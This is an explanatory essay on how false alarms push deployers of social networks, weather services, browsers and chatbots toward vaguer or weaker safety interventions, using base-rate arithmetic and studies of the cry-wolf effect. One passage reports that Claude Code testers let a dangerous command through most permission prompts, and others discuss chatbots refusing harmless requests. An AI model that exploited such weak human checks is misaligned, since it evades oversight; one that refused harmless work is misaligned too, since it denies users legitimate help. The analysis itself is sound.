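# How false alarms lead to vaguer and weaker safety interventions

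## False alarms, and what it means to dilute an intervention

Organisations that run large systems use interventions to prevent harm. For example, a social network labels a doctored photograph, an email provider moves a suspicious message to the junk folder, or a chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen. The organisation that decides when and how to intervene is the deployer. Nearly every intervention depends on a detector, either software or a human reviewer, that has to separate harmful cases from harmless ones on incomplete evidence. The detector can err by triggering an intervention in a harmless case, which is a false alarm (or false positive), or by failing to trigger one in a harmful case, which is a miss (or false negative).

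False alarms get less attention than misses, but they may also do damage, more slowly. People who meet a lot of them may stop paying attention or complain, and a deployer can reduce the complaints by making the intervention softer or less frequent. Whether deployers do this is a separate question from whether it is bad when they do. Both questions depend on arithmetic that people tend to get wrong by intuition.

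### A worked case

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The share of harmful cases before any detector looks at them is the base rate, here 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. The detector catches 95% of the harmful requests (its hit rate) and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). Both figures sound good. The counts come out like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
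|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |
| All requests | about 5,095 | about 994,905 | 1,000,000 |

Of some 5,095 alarms, 95 are correct. This gives a precision, or share of alarms that are correct, of 1.9% (medical writers call this positive predictive value). About 98 alarms in 100 are for harmless requests, even though the detector misjudges only one harmless request in 200. People loosely call both the 98% and the 0.5% a "false-alarm rate", which causes much confusion, but strictly the term refers only to the 0.5%.

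The base rate in this example is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. A footnote compares detecting them to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Computer security faced this problem much earlier. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. A recent survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), still lists this limit among the main causes of fatigue in the analysts who read the alerts. It cites one large operation where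 only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack, far below the 1.9% in this example.

Precision belongs to the detector and the base rate together. Write b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate, and Bayes' theorem gives:

precision = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

With the same detector, precision rises to 66% when 1 request in 100 is harmful, and passes 95% when 1 in 10 is. So a deployer who tests a detector on a sample full of harmful examples will measure a higher precision than the detector will have in deployment, where harmful requests are rarer. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured this effect for one detector on three pools of data. Precision averaged 0.955 in the two pools with base rates of 100% and 82%, but was 0.183 in the third, which had a base rate of 10.5%. The formula predicts 0.177 at that base rate.

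A detector can have high precision even when the base rate is low. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of enforcement at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, while the kinds of violating content it singles out have a prevalence of roughly 0.1% or 0.2%. But precision does not count misses, so a figure like 91% can come from an excellent detector or from one that acts only on the most obvious cases.

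### Moving along the curve, and moving the curve

Most detectors produce a score, and the deployer picks the threshold above which the intervention fires. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate the trade-off with a stylised example from eye medicine. Pressure runs from 0 to 40 units in normal eyes and from 10 to 50 in eyes with glaucoma, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma in every eye at 30 or above will flag some healthy eyes and miss some diseased ones. Lowering the cutoff to 20 would reduce the misses but add false alarms. Because the two ranges overlap, no cutoff eliminates both kinds of error.

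Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. It runs from the bottom left corner, where no case triggers an alarm, to the top right, where every case does. Swets and colleagues give two illustrative points for breast cancer. A radiologist who acts whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5% might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% might raise those figures to 95 and 50.

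Moving along the curve trades one error for the other. Reducing false alarms without adding misses requires better discrimination, which means moving the curve itself up and to the left with better evidence or a better way of combining it. Discrimination is commonly summarized by the area under the curve, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination and equals the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. The area is useful for comparing detectors, but it includes neither a base rate nor a threshold, so it can't show a detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) makes this criticism of risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, noting that the major validation studies typically report the area and rarely the precision at the threshold in use.

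American tornado warnings show both a shift of the curve and a shift along it. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) covers warnings from 1986 to 2016. The curve began to improve in the early 1990s, most likely because of a new radar system. That improvement and a lower threshold in the late 1990s helped raise the share of tornadoes with advance warning from about a quarter in 1986 to nearly 70% in the early 2000s. The share started to drop in 2012 and stayed around 50% from 2013 to 2016. False alarms fell as well. Forecasters had begun to require more evidence before issuing a warning, though their skill at telling tornadic storms from others had not changed. The service also cut its default warning from 45 minutes to 30, which lowered the figures further. Roughly three in four warnings were false at the time, and in Brooks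 and Correia's model, reducing the false share by one percentage point in that part of the curve lowers detection by about two points.

### What an alarm is worth

A precision of 1.9% sounds like the mark of a useless detector, which it isn't. Before the alarm, the chance that a given request was harmful stood at 1 in 10,000. After it, the chance is about 1 in 54. The measure of this change is the likelihood ratio, the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, and in the worked case it is 0.95 / 0.005 = 190. Multiply the odds before the alarm by the ratio and the result is the odds after it: 1 to 9,999 becomes about 1 to 53. On the ROC plot, as Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019) show in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, the ratio for a positive result is the slope of the straight line from the bottom left corner to the point for the chosen threshold. (Many writers take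 it to be the slope of the curve at that point, which is a different quantity.)

An alert is informative if it changes how likely a reader should think the hazard is. The clinical rule of thumb in *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* (2026) treats a likelihood ratio above 10 as strong evidence and one below 2 as hardly any. A ratio of 190 is well above the threshold for strong evidence, yet 98 of every 100 alerts are still false. The people who receive the alerts mostly see the false ones. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, similarly assume that operators can form a fair idea of an alarm system's precision from experience, but not of its hit rate and false-alarm rate.

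Plenty of detectors have much worse ratios. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models as checkers of fabricated citations. At a base rate of 2%, flags from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, were right 4.0% of the time. That is a ratio of about 2, so a flag only doubled the probability that a citation was fabricated. Some models that flagged more citations caught at least 89% of the fabricated ones, but fewer than 3% of their flags were right. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports a similar pattern among detectors of AI-generated images. At a base rate of 1%, nine in ten alerts from an ensemble of detectors would be false, compared with fewer than half from a single detector whose false-alarm rate was about a ninth as high.

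The extreme case is a notice on everything. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%, so the ratio between them is 1. *Mutual Information as a Performance Measure for Binary Predictors* points out that with this ratio, the odds after the test are the same as the odds before. Small print under every chatbot answer may remind people that chatbots make mistakes, but it cannot help anyone pick out the mistaken answer. It may still appeal to deployers because it never misses a case and never singles anybody out.

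### Four forms of dilution

Dilution means making an intervention vaguer, milder, less visible or rarer without improving detection. It takes four forms:

- Vaguer words: Meta's label "Made with AI" became "AI info".
- A milder action: a chatbot that used to refuse a request now answers it and adds a caution.
- A less visible place: a warning that covered a video moves into a menu that viewers have to open.
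- A higher threshold or a narrower scope: a filter that removed posts at 70% confidence now removes them only at 95%, or covers threats but no longer insults.

Vaguer wording eliminates false alarms by changing what counts as one. The label "Made with AI" is false for a photograph that somebody only retouched with an AI tool, while "AI info" is true of it, even though the detector hasn't improved. But readers learn less from the vaguer label about whether the picture was fabricated. A milder action leaves the number of false alarms unchanged but reduces the harm each one does. Moving a notice out of sight also leaves the number unchanged, but fewer people see the notice, even when it is correct.

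A higher threshold, by contrast, removes false alarms, and it often makes the remaining alarms more informative. In the breast cancer figures above, the likelihood ratio is 1.9 at the lenient threshold and 4 at the strict one, but the strict threshold also misses more cancers.

Dilution is not always a mistake, because the intervention may have been too strong to begin with. In the worked case, the deployer inconveniences about 53 harmless users for each harmful request it stops. That is justified if the request concerns a pathogen, but not if it concerns a rude poem. Swets and colleagues argue that the best threshold depends on the base rate and on the harms and benefits of each outcome, so a cutoff that suits a glaucoma clinic will be too lenient for screening the general public. A deployer who finds the threshold too low should raise it. Even the drop in tornado warnings is partly defensible,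 since the warnings that disappeared were mostly for weak tornadoes. But the average notice before a tornado also shrank by about three minutes, and the reduction was similar for strong and weak tornadoes.

Critics can fairly object when a deployer dilutes an intervention instead of improving its discrimination, since either change lets the deployer announce fewer false alarms. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the company's filters would concentrate on illegal and high-severity violations and would require "much higher confidence before taking down content". He said this meant Meta would "catch less bad stuff", according to the remarks reproduced in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid*. Index on Censorship, a free-expression group, agreed that the policies needed review but objected that Meta was scaling the filters back when it could have asked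 how to improve them. The first figures afterwards fit a trade of fewer false alarms for more misses. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, Meta reported half as many enforcement mistakes, while violent content, bullying and harassment rose on Facebook. To tell dilution from better discrimination, an outsider needs figures on misses as well as false alarms, and deployers do not always publish the misses. For example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier led to about 85% fewer biology requests being diverted to a weaker model, but gives no miss rate.

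### From false alarms to a weaker intervention

The claim is that false alarms reduce people's trust in an intervention they encounter and bring complaints to the deployer, who then weakens the intervention instead of improving the detector. Meta accepts at least the first step, writing in *False Positive Volume*, a page that explains one of its metrics, that mistaken enforcement "can erode trust and create frustration". Meta adds that the number of mistakes grows with the amount of enforcement even when precision holds steady, so a deployer that acts on more content can face more complaints even if its detector has not got worse.

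False alarms may not lead to a weaker intervention, because any step in the chain could fail. People may keep acting on alarms that are often wrong. The loudest complaints may come from users whose posts the deployer was right to remove. A deployer may cut an intervention back to save money, please a government or keep up with a laxer competitor, and cite false alarms because they are a respectable reason. It may also respond to false alarms by paying for a better detector instead of weakening the intervention.

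Meta's 2025 change is a poor test of the claim because the company loosened its hate-speech rules at the same time, and filter errors do not explain a decision to permit more. The tornado record is a better test because it has something close to a control group. The same weather service issues severe thunderstorm warnings, which drew no comparable pressure over false alarms, and their performance barely changed in 2012. Brooks and Correia connect the higher threshold for tornado warnings to calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, especially the one in Joplin, Missouri. However, they infer the motive from the timing of the change and the pattern of the warnings, not from any record of a decision.

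## How people respond to alarms that are often wrong

The path from false alarms to weaker interventions starts with the people who receive the alarms. Psychologists studied such people in control rooms and cockpits long before chatbots existed. They call it the cry-wolf effect when people respond less often, or more slowly, after experiencing false alarms. The effect is easy to produce in a laboratory but much harder to find in the field, partly because people there often have options besides obeying or ignoring the alarm.

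Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance means not acting while it is silent. A nurse complies by running to a bedside when a monitor beeps, and relies on the monitor by staying at the desk when it hasn't beeped. Manzey and colleagues take the distinction from earlier work by Meyer, who held that false alarms mainly damage compliance and misses mainly damage reliance. If that is right, a deployer who raises the alarm threshold to restore compliance may lose some reliance.

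People may fail to respond to an alarm because they notice it but think it is wrong (disbelief), or because they have heard it so often that they no longer notice it (habituation). Disbelief depends on how often the alarm is wrong, while habituation depends on how often it sounds, so even an alarm that is always right can cause habituation. Most studies record only whether people responded, which makes it hard to tell the two apart.

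### Alarms that nobody could check

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 students, who operated a simulated chemical plant. About six containers a minute passed a control station, where a detector turned a light green or red. The students had five seconds to send each container for rework or let it pass, while also doing mental arithmetic. The detector caught 80% of the bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones, a likelihood ratio of only 2. The experimenters kept the detector the same and varied the share of bad containers from about 1 in 20 to about 4 in 5. This set the precision, the share of alarms that were correct, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, with a different group of students for each level.

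The 56 students in the first experiment could not check whether an alarm was correct, but they knew how reliable the alarms were because they had practised on 100 containers with feedback and then seen the true counts of hits, misses and false alarms. By the second block of trials, students responded to about 16% of alarms when the precision (the share of alarms that were correct) was 0.1, and to almost all of them when it was 0.7 or 0.9. The response rate jumped between 0.5 and 0.7.

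These averages combine different strategies. Of the 35 students who faced a precision of 0.5 or lower, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, another 16 responded to only some, and the remaining three responded to practically all of them. Responding to only some alarms resembles what psychologists call probability matching, in which people who expect 30% of alarms to be true respond to about 30% of them. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993) had found probability matching in about 90% of 138 students, who faced alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 10% used an all-or-none strategy. A 1995 article by Bliss and two colleagues described the same pattern. In Manzey's experiment, the students who mixed their responses tended to respond more often than matching would predict. For instance, they responded to 47% of alarms at a precision of 0.3 and to 66% at 0.5.

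Responding to some alarms and ignoring others is a poor strategy when people can't tell the alarms apart. At a precision of 0.3, a student who ignores every alarm is right 70% of the time, while one who responds to a random 47% of them is right about 51% of the time. The students gained two points for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one, so ignoring every alarm (the extreme cry-wolf effect) was the best strategy. It also left more time for the arithmetic, and students in the low-precision groups completed more of it. Manzey and colleagues accept that ignoring the alarms could be rational here, though not in terms of safety. They suggest that the students who mixed their responses were reluctant to do nothing while an alarm was showing.

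Cry-wolf effects can also include slower responses. According to Manzey and colleagues, people in a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues mostly responded quickly when precision was 0.39 or higher, but clearly slowed down at 0.25, the lowest level tested.

### Alarms that people could check

In the second experiment, 80 new students could also press a button to see a heat image of the container. The image was always accurate, but each check took about eight seconds and interrupted the arithmetic. Manzey and colleagues expected students to check mostly when precision was near 0.5 and to keep ignoring alarms when it was 0.1, since an alarm that is wrong nine times in ten leaves little uncertainty.

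The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Checking was the most common response at every precision up to 0.7. Even at 0.1, where nine in ten alarms were false, no student ignored more than 90% of the alarms. At 0.9, students complied with most alarms without checking and accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container. At 0.1, they would not accept the same risk of letting a bad one through, although both errors lost them the same number of points. The least precise alarms therefore led to the best decisions, with 98% of responses to alarms correct at a precision of 0.1, compared with 82% at 0.7.

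The checking took time, and students whose alarms had a precision of 0.5 or lower completed about 61 arithmetic orders on average, compared with about 75 in the first experiment. In the third experiment (60 students), each check took longer, about 14 seconds, but this barely changed the pattern. A heavier workload brought the cry-wolf effect back. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students also had to exchange coolant between tanks, and those whose alarms had a precision of 0.1 ignored most of them. At a precision of 0.3, students still mainly checked.

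The results on reliance mostly support Meyer. In the first experiment, none of the students for whom at least half of the red lights were false checked the green lights. They still trusted the green lights after losing trust in the red ones. Manzey and colleagues cite other experiments in which false alarms reduced both kinds of trust, so the two may not be fully separate. A small increase in misses can also reduce reliance. In the second experiment, when the share of correct green lights fell from 98% to 93%, the share that students checked rose from zero to about 40%. A deployer who raises a threshold to reduce false alarms may therefore lose more trust than expected from a few additional misses.

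### Air traffic control

Air traffic controllers can check their alarms, like the students who had a check button. Their software issues a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close together, and the controllers already have the radar picture in front of them. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined the radar tracks around 497 alerts from five facilities. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. At about that level, some of Manzey's students ignored nearly all alarms when they could not check them. But facilities with a higher share of false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true ones, and aircraft there did not lose their required separation more often.

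This is good evidence against the simple view that frequent false alarms make people ignore alerts, though five facilities is a small sample for such a comparison. Wickens and colleagues also found that controllers often acted before the alert sounded. Acting early shows skill at watching the radar but reveals little about whether controllers trust the alert.

*Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) warned that nuisance alerts are distracting and can desensitise people. It noted much anecdotal evidence of a high rate of such alerts in air traffic control, but few formal studies. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief. Competent controllers should ignore nuisance alerts, however, so a low overall response rate doesn't show that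 they miss true ones. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a more worrying system in West Africa, which produced 315 conflict alerts over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false. The result from the five facilities can't be extended to that system.

### Tornadoes and hurricanes

Tornado warnings are a harder test, because the public has neither radar nor training. Roughly three in four American tornado warnings are false, and meteorologists call this share the false-alarm ratio.

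The most serious evidence of a cry-wolf effect concerns deaths and injuries. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more casualties in areas with higher false-alarm ratios, after controlling for tornado strength, length of advance warning and other factors. Trainor et al. (2015) surveyed 804 residents of counties that had received tornado warnings and found that those in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to report taking protective action. In their model, a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of acting. Trainor et al. urge significant caution in interpreting this result, which they believed to be the first direct quantitative evidence of such a link.

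In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) report four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states. Neither their county's false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who perceived more false alarms were somewhat more likely to act. However, the surveys may have missed a real effect because most respondents' counties had similarly high ratios. The average respondent lived in a county where almost 90% of warnings had been false, and for about 30% of respondents, every warning over five years had been false.

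It is also unclear how false alarms could have the effect that Trainor et al. found. People should need some idea of how often an alarm is wrong before they disbelieve it, but in both surveys their impressions had little or no connection with their county's record. In Trainor et al.'s survey, 64.8% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at only 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, though the official ratio in most areas was above 50%. The students in Manzey's experiment learned how often the alarm was wrong from 100 trials with immediate feedback, while a household receives far fewer warnings and may never learn whether a tornado touched down a few miles away.

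Residents don't count false alarms the way forecasters do. When Trainor et al. asked respondents what a false alarm was, 41.1% described an event that didn't develop as predicted, and 35.2% described a warning without good cause. Another 6.8% described a malfunction or a siren test, and 2.3% said false alarms don't exist. Someone who saw a violent storm pass nearby may think the warning was justified even if no tornado formed.

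Reviewers sometimes disagree about what a study found. Lim and colleagues list an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn among those that found no false-alarm effect, while Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, list it among those that found one. For hurricanes, Hembach-Stunden and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Dow and Cutter that found no clear cry-wolf effect. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, called the research on tornado warnings "incomplete and inconclusive", which is also a fair description of the research since then.

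Comparing counties is difficult partly because those with many false alarms also differ in wealth, housing and background risk. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning people in Britain to forecasts of different quality. In each of ten imaginary seasons, participants received 500 points and a forecast, then decided how much they would pay for protection against extreme weather. About 57% of warnings were false in the group with many false alarms, compared with 28% in the group with more accurate forecasts. People who had experienced the poorer forecasts would pay less after a warning, but not less without one, as Meyer would predict. The effect was small, and people responded much more strongly to the probability stated in the forecast than to the history of false alarms.

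### Browser warnings

Web browsers show warnings on a far larger scale than any experiment does. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded whether users of Firefox and Google Chrome left the page or clicked through after more than 25 million warnings, nearly all of them shown in May and June 2013. Browsers show malware and phishing warnings for sites on a list that Google maintains, which contains very few errors. They show an SSL warning when they can't confirm a website's identity. Somebody may be intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has just set up the server badly.

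| Warning | False alarms | Clicked through, Firefox | Clicked through, Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Negligible | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | Negligible | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | Probably many, but not measured | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In both browsers, people overrode the error-prone warning most often, as the cry-wolf effect would predict. But the warnings also differed in wording, appearance and the danger they described. Akhawe and Felt also could not identify which SSL warnings were false. Overriding a false alarm is the right decision, so a high override rate may partly reflect good judgement.

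Chrome's users clicked through SSL warnings about twice as often as Firefox's, although both browsers were warning about the same kind of problem. Several differences between the browsers may have contributed to this gap. Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome required one, though Akhawe and Felt doubt that this explains much. Firefox's warning page also had a picture of a policeman. Chrome did not let users bypass warnings on certain important sites, such as PayPal, so its figures excluded some cases where people would have been most careful. Akhawe and Felt calculate that this could account for up to 15 percentage points of the 37-point gap. By default, Firefox also saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. If people often return to badly configured sites, Chrome would have shown them many more false alarms.

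A comparison within Chrome holds the browser and the layout constant. The most common SSL error, an untrusted issuer, made up 56% of the warnings, and users clicked through 81.8% of them. Expired certificates made up 17.6% of the warnings, and users clicked through 57.4% of those. About half of the clicks through the untrusted-issuer warning came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of warning fatigue, which is close to habituation. Another possible explanation they give for the difference in click-through rates is that an expired certificate surprises people because the site used to work.

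People can disbelieve a true alarm even without a history of false ones. Users clicked through between 11.2% and 24.9% of Chrome's malware warnings, depending on the week. Akhawe and Felt suspect that the rate was affected by cases where a well-known site accidentally loaded an advertisement from a malicious source. Users trusted the site, so they may not have believed the warning.

### Alerts in AI systems

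The clearest recent figures on habituation come from Claude Code, a programming agent that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they read some of its requests.

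Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The figure was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline looks like habituation, but five in six testers let the command through even early on, so repetition within the session can't be the main cause of the low blocking rate. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic published the figures to explain its decision to replace the prompts with an automated check, which the figures support.

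*WatchGuardian* (2025), a smaller study, describes a smartwatch that alerts wearers when it detects an action they want to stop doing. Early errors, mostly false alarms, could make wearers distrust the watch. When it later got something right, one participant recalled, "I thought it was just luck!" This evidence comes from interviews, so it illustrates how wearers can lose trust but doesn't measure how often they do.

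People can also trust an unreliable AI system too much. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) studied advice rather than alarms. Misleading advice lowered accuracy from 51% to 34% among non-experts in an art task, and from 51% to 44% among professionals in a dermatology task. In another task, performance dropped sharply when the experimenters made the AI system worse partway through, and people only partly adapted. In the art task, participants who were less affected by bad advice tended to do worse when the advice was good, so people who learn to distrust a system do not necessarily learn when to distrust it.

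*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a browser extension that warns people about problems in chatbot answers. It identifies false alarms and habituation as risks, and calls for longer trials to find out whether people still pay attention once the novelty wears off. A proper test of the cry-wolf effect would need to vary the false-alarm rate of an AI system's warnings and follow its users for months, which none of these studies did.

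### When the effect appears

Experiments give the strongest support to the idea that people's responses depend on whether they can check an alarm. Manzey's students ignored alarms they couldn't check, but stopped ignoring them once they could, unless they were too busy. The five air traffic facilities fit this pattern, as does the advice in *Are You Sure?* (2026), a user study of AI agents, which concludes that a good warning should interrupt people and be easy to verify. A permission prompt can be hard to verify even though it shows the command, because reading dozens of commands properly takes a lot of work.

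Whether someone should act on an alarm also depends on how bad each kind of error would be. If a miss is m times as bad as a needless response, acting is worthwhile whenever precision is above 1/(1 + m). In the simulated plant the two errors were equally bad, so the threshold was 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1. Someone who can reach a basement in a minute has good reason to go there even if three warnings in four are false, while someone who must drive away from a mobile home faces a harder choice. However, people do not follow this arithmetic closely. Bliss found that the urgency of an alarm changed response rates only modestly.

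The evidence on training is weaker, because trained controllers differ from students in many other ways. Technical skill may even reduce compliance. Firefox users on Linux, who are probably more expert, clicked through the browser's warnings more often than other users did. Where missing a real danger would be very harmful and nobody can check whether an alarm is correct, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring people to respond every time, as airline pilots already must for collision-avoidance alerts.

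A deployer can rarely give the public binding orders, and many of its interventions don't let people choose whether to comply. People can ignore a warning label, but a user whose harmless request is refused by a chatbot can't override the refusal, despite usually knowing that the alarm is false. The user can only rephrase the request, complain or go to another provider, so false alarms of this kind won't show up as lower compliance.

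## Why deployers respond by weakening the intervention

Users can complain when a chatbot refuses a harmless request, so the deployer hears about many of its false alarms. It hears far less about the harms an intervention prevents, because nobody reports a harm that didn't happen. It also hears less about the harmful requests a detector misses, because the people who made them have no reason to report them, and the damage may come to light months later or never.

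False alarms also far outnumber misses when harm is rare. The chatbot in the worked case produced about 5,000 false alarms and 5 misses per million requests. Suppose every error, of either kind, has a 1 in 50 chance of reaching the deployer. The deployer will receive about 100 complaints about false alarms and will probably hear of no misses. Some of the 95 people the chatbot was right to refuse may complain too, and their messages will look much like the others.

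### Which errors reach the deployer

The data companies routinely collect shows annoyance better than prevented harm. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. Annoyed users may stay away, which lowers the return rate, but preventing a death hardly affects it. OpenAI also lets people appeal bans, but no one files an appeal when it fails to ban someone it should have.

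One miss became visible after a mass shooting. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account, and the company banned it after human review. OpenAI did not alert the police because it saw no sign of "credible and imminent planning", as its vice president of global policy later wrote to a Canadian minister (O'Leary, 2026). The user later carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which eight people died. OpenAI discovered the person's second account only after the perpetrator's name became public.

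Concern about false alarms was part of OpenAI's public defence of its threshold for referring users to the police. According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company, some employees had wanted to contact the police. OpenAI told a newspaper that referring users too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced.

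A deployer that counts only the errors it hears about will set its threshold too high. As before, the right threshold is 1/(1 + m) if a miss is m times as bad as a false alarm. But if a false alarm is k times as likely as a miss to reach the deployer, the deployer will act as though a miss were only m/k times as bad. For example, if a miss is 99 times as bad, the right threshold is 1%. If false alarms are also ten times as likely to reach the deployer, it will wait until the probability is about 9%.

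### The quick remedy

A deployer that wants fewer complaints can raise a threshold or rewrite a label within days. Making the system better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones takes longer, partly because harmful examples are hard to find. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is about one in every 2,000 messages. Experts then have to judge the examples, and they disagree. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. More than 170 clinicians worked on the October 2025 update over several months. A deployer can still do this slower work, as Anthropic did when it retrained a classifier after the June 2026 complaints about Claude Fable 5, but the complaints continue in the meantime.

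The quick remedy also appears to work to a manager who looks only at reported errors. Suppose that a higher threshold halves the false alarms in the worked case but triples the misses, from 5 to 15. If the deployer has a 1 in 50 chance of hearing about each error, complaints about false alarms will fall from about 100 to about 50, and the deployer will probably still hear of no misses.

Vaguer wording also appeals to deployers because a label like "AI info" is hard to prove wrong. If a labeled image later turns out to be a harmful fake, the deployer can still point out that it warned people.

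### Correct warnings that look like false alarms

Deployers may also weaken interventions that were right, because a correct warning about an unlikely event usually looks like a mistake. When a forecaster correctly gives a 5% chance of disaster, nothing happens 19 times out of 20. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, villagers respond to such a warning, find no wolf and decide the boy is an alarmist. Fewer come the second time. On the third day nobody comes, and a wolf eats them all. The boy argues that a false alarm does much less harm than a missed wolf. At 5%, checking is worthwhile if missing the wolf would be more than 19 times as bad as a wasted trip.

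The villagers stopped believing the boy far too soon. Even if he is right that each warning has a 5% chance of coming true, 20 in a row will come to nothing about 36% of the time. If the villagers suspect the true chance is only 1%, each uneventful warning favors their estimate over his by a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. They would need 56 uneventful warnings in a row to reach a ratio of 10, which clinicians treat as strong evidence. For pandemics, one of the parable's examples, no one would see that many warnings in a lifetime.

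A reader commenting on the parable compared two boys. One says each day that there is a 5% chance of a wolf that evening. The other shouts that there is a wolf whenever he thinks the chance is at least 5%. Villagers who panic at the first boy have misunderstood him, but they would understandably ignore the second, just as people ignore car alarms. Most automated interventions resemble the second boy because they block or refuse without giving a probability, so the user hears an accusation that is usually unfair.

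Police referrals have the same difficulty. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the Tumbler Ridge account. It will probably also refer more people who would never have hurt anyone. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), but it gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), so outsiders can't tell whether 200 is too many or too few.

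### When only misses are punished

Banks face almost the opposite incentives. They must report suspicious transactions to the government, which uses the reports to decide what to investigate. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, built an economic model of this arrangement. "Crying wolf" here means reporting so much that the reports lose their value, which is different from the cry-wolf effect on people who receive alarms. The model rests on five assumptions:

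- A report is short, so the bank can't pass on everything it knows.
- The government fines the bank for failing to report a transaction that it later prosecutes, but never for reporting an innocent one.
- The bank is never certain, because any transaction could be money laundering.
- The bank has to monitor all transactions in order to report the suspicious ones, and both tasks cost money.
- Nobody can reconstruct afterwards what the bank knew when it made its decision.

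In the model, monitoring gives the bank either a high or a low signal of suspicion for each transaction. Write q for the probability that a transaction with a low signal is laundering anyway, I for the probability that the government uncovers the truth about an unreported transaction, F for the fine and c for the cost of filing a report. The bank will report even the low-signal transactions if:

qIF > c

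For example, let q be 1 in 1,000, I be 1 in 10 and c be $50. With any fine above $500,000, the bank saves money by reporting everything. Investigators then learn nothing from the reports, just as users learn nothing from a notice under every chatbot answer, and the government prosecutes no more laundering than it would with no reports. Society is worse off than it would be without fines, because the bank still pays for the monitoring and the paperwork. Fines that are too low also fail, because the bank stops monitoring. Prosecutions are highest when fines are between these extremes.

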